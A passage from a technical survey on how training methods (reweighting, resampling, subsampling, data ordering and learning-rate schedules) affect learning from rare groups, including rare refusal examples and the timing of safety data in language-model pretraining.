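| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 in favor of A | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin did much better for group B than the single reward model trained on 10-to-1 data, without doing worse for group A. However, MaxMin's training data had equal numbers of users from both groups, so the second row is a fairer comparison. Compared with that row, its advantage for group B is eight points in the first data set and only two or three in the others. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could be chance. The developer also has to decide how many groups to look for.

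Protecting the worst-served group hurts the majority more when preferences conflict directly. If 95% of patients want reassurance first, 5% want the prognosis first, and each group gains equally from getting its way, the max-min solution is to choose between the two at random with equal odds. This raises the minority's chance of a suitable answer from zero to 50% but lowers the majority's from 100% to 50%.

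A chatbot that knows each user's preference can avoid this trade-off. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should aim for this. Personalization also has risks, such as manipulating users and reinforcing what they already believe. Gârbacea therefore proposes limiting it with safety rules that apply to everyone, so a user could choose to hear a prognosis first but could not turn off refusals of dangerous requests.

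## Reweighting, resampling and ordering the data

A developer who knows which examples are rare can give their loss more weight, show them more often or move them to a different point in training. These methods change the average gradient and the gradient noise by different amounts, so whether each one works helps show why a network learned the rare examples poorly.

### The same average gradient with different noise

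*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares two ways to correct a data set in which one group is too small. Suppose the group makes up a share *f* of the data and should make up a share *a*. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example in the group by *a*/*f*. Resampling leaves the losses unchanged and draws from the group with probability *a*.

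If every member of the group has gradient g and every other example has gradient h, both methods give the same average gradient, ag + (1 − a)h. The mean squared length of a single-example gradient is different:

resampling: a|g|² + (1 − a)|h|²

reweighting: (a²/f)|g|² + ((1 − a)²/(1 − f))|h|²

When f is much smaller than a, the factor a²/f is large, because reweighting concentrates the group's influence in a few very large steps.

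An and colleagues illustrate the consequences with one parameter θ and two groups. The first group's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and flat wherever θ is positive. The second group's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and flat wherever θ is negative. The groups should count for 40% and 60% of the loss, which makes θ = 1 the better minimum, but they make up 90% and 10% of the data. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per step, each step multiplies the mean squared distance from a minimum by:

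| Method | Near θ = 1 (the better minimum) | Near θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Reweighting | 1.30 | 0.64 |

SGD cannot stay near a minimum where this number is greater than 1, according to the stability criterion of Wu and colleagues. Reweighting therefore makes the better minimum unstable and leaves the worse one stable.

Near θ = 1, only steps that use the second group move θ. Under resampling, 60% of steps use that group and each halves the distance to the minimum, so the expected squared distance is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55 per step. Under reweighting, only 10% of steps use the second group, but each has a weight of 6, so it overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. The expected squared distance is then multiplied by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.30 per step. If training starts at θ = 1.1, the first five examples from the second group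 move θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The second group has no gradient once θ is negative, so θ settles at −1.

This is the clearest case in which gradient noise drives training away from a solution that suits a rare group. Full-batch gradient descent on the same reweighted loss has a stability value of 0.49, so it stays at θ = 1. Even batches of two would be enough to keep SGD there, with a value of 0.90. But the reweighting itself causes the instability. Without it, the value at θ = 1 is 0.925, so SGD could stay there, although the unweighted loss is lower at θ = −1.

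The problem gets worse as the group gets rarer. Suppose a developer wants a group that makes up one example in a thousand to count for half of the loss, and the group's loss has a curvature of 1 in a direction that common examples do not use. The highest stable learning rates are:

| Batch size | Resampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

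Reweighting can lead SGD to the worse of two minima even at a low learning rate. An and colleagues show this for the same group shares, using V-shaped losses and a continuous approximation to SGD. Under reweighting, the gradient variance is about 180 times as high near the better minimum as near the worse one, so SGD drifts toward the worse one. Under resampling, the variance is about equal at both, and SGD spends most of its time at the better one.

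However, this result describes where SGD ends up after unlimited training. The time SGD takes to leave a minimum is roughly proportional to e^(2h/(ηv)), where h is the height of the barrier, η the learning rate and v the gradient variance. With reweighting, this factor at the better minimum is about 22 for the learning rate of 0.12 that An and colleagues used, but about e³⁷⁰ for 0.001. A low learning rate would therefore keep SGD at the better minimum for any realistic length of training.

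Resampling also did better in their experiments with neural networks. One task was to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, and about one in nine did. The chance of ranking a customer who opened an account above one who did not rose from 92.8% to 95.2% with resampling, but only to 93.1% with reweighting. In a test on house prices, resampling reduced the mean squared error by 23% and reweighting by 10–13%.

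Noise may not be the only reason, because both experiments used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. If a parameter gets gradients only from rare examples, multiplying the loss on those examples by 500 hardly changes its steps. Resampling does change them, because the gradients arrive more often. By the earlier estimate for Adam, with p = 0.001 and batches of 100, such a parameter moves at 30% of full speed with or without reweighting, but at 99% if resampling raises the rare examples' share to half.

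### Balancing groups in practice

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested resampling on four data sets that contain a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, for example, the clue is the background. Most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, and the exceptions form the smallest groups.

The researchers compared seven methods, including the following four. Ordinary training uses the data as they are. Resampling draws equally from every group (Idrissi and colleagues call this "reweighting", but it changes how often examples appear, not their loss). Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Group DRO repeatedly increases the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

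| Data set | Ordinary | Resampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair color) | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Subsampling cuts every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. This keeps only 5,548 images, or about 3%, yet it raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points. The network already had enough images of blond men to do better on them, but it had learned from the common images to rely on gender. This suggests that imbalance and conflict between groups caused the low accuracy, though discarding common examples also removes the gradient noise they produce.

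Batch size results give weak evidence against noise as the main obstacle to learning from rare examples. Idrissi and colleagues tried batches of 2 to 128 images and kept the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. On Waterbirds, the best setting for every method used batches of 2 or 4. If noise were the main obstacle, large batches should have done best. The evidence is weak because the number of epochs was fixed, so small batches also gave the network many more training steps.

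Balancing groups requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to, at least in the held-out data used to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 17 points for these four methods. Resampling also needed careful regularization. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, it lost 12 points on average, while subsampling lost only 1.5.

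LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied this decline more closely in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They balanced the classes instead of the groups, which requires no group labels, and trained until the networks had almost completely fitted the data. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both resampling and reweighting, and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the smallest group in the smaller class, whose few examples had too much influence.

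Resampling did not prevent the collapse, so the extra noise from reweighting was probably not the main problem. This is compatible with An and colleagues' result, because the classes in these data sets differed in size by a factor of less than eight, and the effect they found is strongest with much larger weights, small batches and high learning rates.

Subsampling prevented the collapse on both data sets but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Land birds are the larger class there, so balancing the classes removed more than two-thirds of them, including most of the few shown against water. As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues discard some of the larger class and then resample what remains. This outperformed all three simpler methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and greatly reduced the collapse on CelebA.

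### Why the effect of reweighting can fade

Reweighting may stop working even when it causes no instability. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most weights no longer had any visible effect. L2 regularization (which penalizes large parameters) and batch normalization (which rescales a network's internal signals) each restored some of the effect, but dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) did not.

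The form of the loss explains the fading. Let m be an example's margin, meaning how far the score of the correct class exceeds the score of the other. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. This matters a lot when the margin is 3, but very little when it is 100. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep increasing its margins, so the weights matter less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalize this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

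The effect of importance weights does not have to fade. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of fading all used losses that fall exponentially as the margin m grows. With a loss that falls as 1/m, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margin becomes.

A network can also fit the rare examples and still fail on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA with reweighted groups. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of training images and 25.6% of new images in the worst group. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of new images in the worst group.

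Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn the fit that requires the least memorization. A network that relies on gender classifies most of the images correctly and has to memorize only the exceptions. In their simulations, wider models no longer did worse on rare groups when the researchers removed the misleading feature or made all groups equally large. Their explanation does not involve gradient noise, so if it is right, larger batches are unlikely to solve the problem.

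Reweighting can still help if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

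They explain this with a simplified two-layer model trained on the average gradient in infinitely small steps, which eliminates noise. If the common classes are R times larger than the rare ones, the model takes √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as to tell the common ones apart. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size makes the two times equal, but the model eventually reaches the same solution with or without the weights. This is good evidence for the low-frequency explanation, because reweighting speeds up learning of rare classes even without noise.

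The fading should matter less in language-model pretraining, because the model never fits all its training text. It is more likely to matter when a developer fine-tunes a model for many epochs on a small set of refusals.

### The cost of repeating rare examples

Resampling can repeat rare examples many times. Suppose a data set of a million examples contains 1,000 disguised dangerous requests, and a developer resamples so that they make up half of all draws. After a million draws, each dangerous request has appeared about 500 times, while 61% of the other examples have never appeared. The model could easily memorize the 1,000 requests without learning to recognize new disguises.

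Reweighting avoids the repetition but increases each example's influence just as much, so it carries a similar risk of overfitting. A milder correction makes weights or sampling rates inversely proportional to the square root of frequency. Several earlier studies cited by Zhao and Thrampoulidis found this reliable. With resampling at these rates, the dangerous requests would make up about 3% of draws, and each would appear about 31 times.

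Strong resampling can also cause false refusals. Suppose the same data set contains 9,000 harmless catalogue entries that resemble the dangerous requests, so that 10% of catalogue entries are dangerous. If the developer resamples the dangerous entries so that they fill half of all draws, they make up about 99% of the catalogue entries the model sees. When the model cannot tell whether a new entry is dangerous, its training data will usually favor refusing, even though answering would be the better guess in real use. Resampling the harmless entries as well would reduce this problem.

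New examples are better than repeated ones if the developer can get them, because resampling can't add ways of disguising harmful requests that are missing from the data. In refusal experiments by Li and colleagues, making the requests more varied made the model safer without increasing their number.

### Placing rare data early or late

Ganesh and colleagues found that recent batches affect a network most, so a developer might save a rare group's examples for the end of training to strengthen learning from them. But the learning rate is usually lowest then. If it falls linearly to zero, its average over the last tenth of training is a tenth of its average over the whole run, so under plain SGD, examples placed there would move the parameters about a tenth as far as the same examples spread evenly. With cosine decay to zero, a common schedule that flattens out near the end, the figure is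 about a sixtieth.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with the text either in random order or sorted by estimated quality, best first or best last. At a constant learning rate, training on the best text last gave a much lower loss on high-quality text than random order did, and training on it first gave the worst result. When the learning rate decayed to near zero, most of the advantage of training on the best text last disappeared.

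Learning-rate decay reduces the effect of gradient noise, but it also reduces what the model learns from each new example. Luo and colleagues got around this trade-off in two ways. They either let the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak, or kept it constant and averaged the parameters from the last six saved versions of the model, which smooths out noise without shrinking the steps. Combining these methods with sorted data raised the average benchmark score by 1.64 percentage points over random order with standard decay. The gain was larger when high-quality text was scarce, which is closer to the case of a rare group.

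Placing the data early avoids the low learning rate but gives the model more time to forget it. Suppose an example's effect is proportional to the learning rate when it appears, and that later training erases the effect at a speed also proportional to the learning rate. At a constant rate, examples at the very end have the largest effect on the finished model because nothing comes afterwards to erase them. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero, the surviving effect is proportional to

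s × e^(−cs²/2)

where s is the fraction of training still to come and c measures how quickly the model forgets at the peak learning rate. The effect is largest when s = 1/√c. With c = 25, the best time is 80% of the way through training, and an example in the last 1% has less than a tenth of the effect it would have had then.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find the best point in training to place special data. The method tests a finished model on its own training batches, in their original order, to see which ones it retained best. In models with 610 million parameters, placing special data where the finished model's loss was lowest gave the best results. When the learning rate dropped suddenly during training, that point came before the drop.

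*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found, in more than 250 training runs, that the best order for the data reversed when the learning-rate schedule changed. In the main experiments, the researchers took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on web text and trained it further on web and mathematical text, keeping the total amount of each fixed. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, the model learned the mathematics better if it came early, mixed with web text. When the rate was constant, the model learned better from a block of pure mathematics at the end.

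The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics first appeared and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best decay took up the last 10–40% of the period containing mathematics. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction. Adding more curated text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly hurt with cosine decay. In both studies, though, the special data was a large part of the later training, so a group that makes up one in a thousand examples might behave differently.

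For randomly ordered data, a very low final learning rate is usually best. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate decaying linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter whose learning rate decayed only to a tenth of its peak. They attribute the benefit partly to averaging out gradient noise late in training. Rare examples in randomly ordered data appear throughout training, so most arrive before the learning rate gets very low. But the comparison used average loss, so it does not show whether loss on rare examples was also lower.

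Pretraining without learning rate decay may be better if the model will learn its refusals later, during fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning if the learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining after a short warm-up. This result again concerns general performance, not rare refusals.

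The order of training data can affect gradient noise as well as when the model sees each example. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that random order produced more gradient noise than ordered data in models with 14 to 70 million parameters. If ordered data helps a small model, the benefit may come partly from lower noise.

### When to introduce safety data

Developers can include safety data in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares different starting points for this data, using models with 1.7 billion parameters pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Some versions also contained harmful text marked with a special tag. The models trained only on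 safe text until the safety data was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth model received no safety data.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model with no safety data in pretraining was the least safe straight after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless math problems can weaken refusals, and the differences between the models were clearest after the researchers did this. Starting at about 20% then gave the best result.

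Introducing safety data from the start of training worked best with a different generation method, SafeBeam, which discards partial answers that the model considers likely to be followed by the tag for harmful text. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful content, and that longer training helps the model form this link. They also found that the models' internal representations separated safe from harmful text more clearly when the safety data came earlier. For ordinary generation, they suggest that a model may integrate safety lessons more deeply if it already understands language in general.

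A later start also meant less safety data in total, so the experiment does not isolate timing. The amount of data cannot fully explain the results, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. But the starting point also determined how long the model trained without any text about harmful subjects, which could have its own effect. The error bars come from repeatedly sampling answers from the models, so they do not show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated pretraining.

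These results are evidence against adding as much safety data as early as possible. The researchers did not vary gradient noise or measure rare kinds of request separately, so the results provide little evidence about either.

### Choosing a remedy for each cause

The remedies address different causes, and most have a cost for either the rare group or the common ones:

| Change | Cause it mainly addresses | Main cost or limit |
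|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, with the same learning rate and number of steps | Gradient noise | More data and computation |
| Lower final learning rate | Noise late in training | The model learns little from data placed at the end |
| Averaging late versions of the model | Noise late in training | Works less well than decay on randomly ordered data |
| Adam or Muon instead of SGD | Low frequency | Less benefit if most batches contain no rare examples |
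| Reweighting | Low frequency | Unstable with large weights and small batches; can fade |
| Resampling | Low frequency, and noise from the irregular arrival of rare examples | Overfitting of repeated examples |
| Subsampling common examples | Imbalance and misleading clues | Loses information about common cases |
| More varied examples | Missing cases, and conflict if they include harmless look-alikes | Someone has to find or write them |

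A developer can narrow down the cause by tracking the loss on the rare group separately. If the group's training loss is high but falling steadily, the group probably needs more steps, more frequent examples or a different optimizer. If its training loss fluctuates, and drops when the learning rate falls or the batch size rises, noise is a more likely cause. If its training loss is low but the model fails on new examples, the model needs more varied examples, and showing it the same ones more often will probably make the problem worse.
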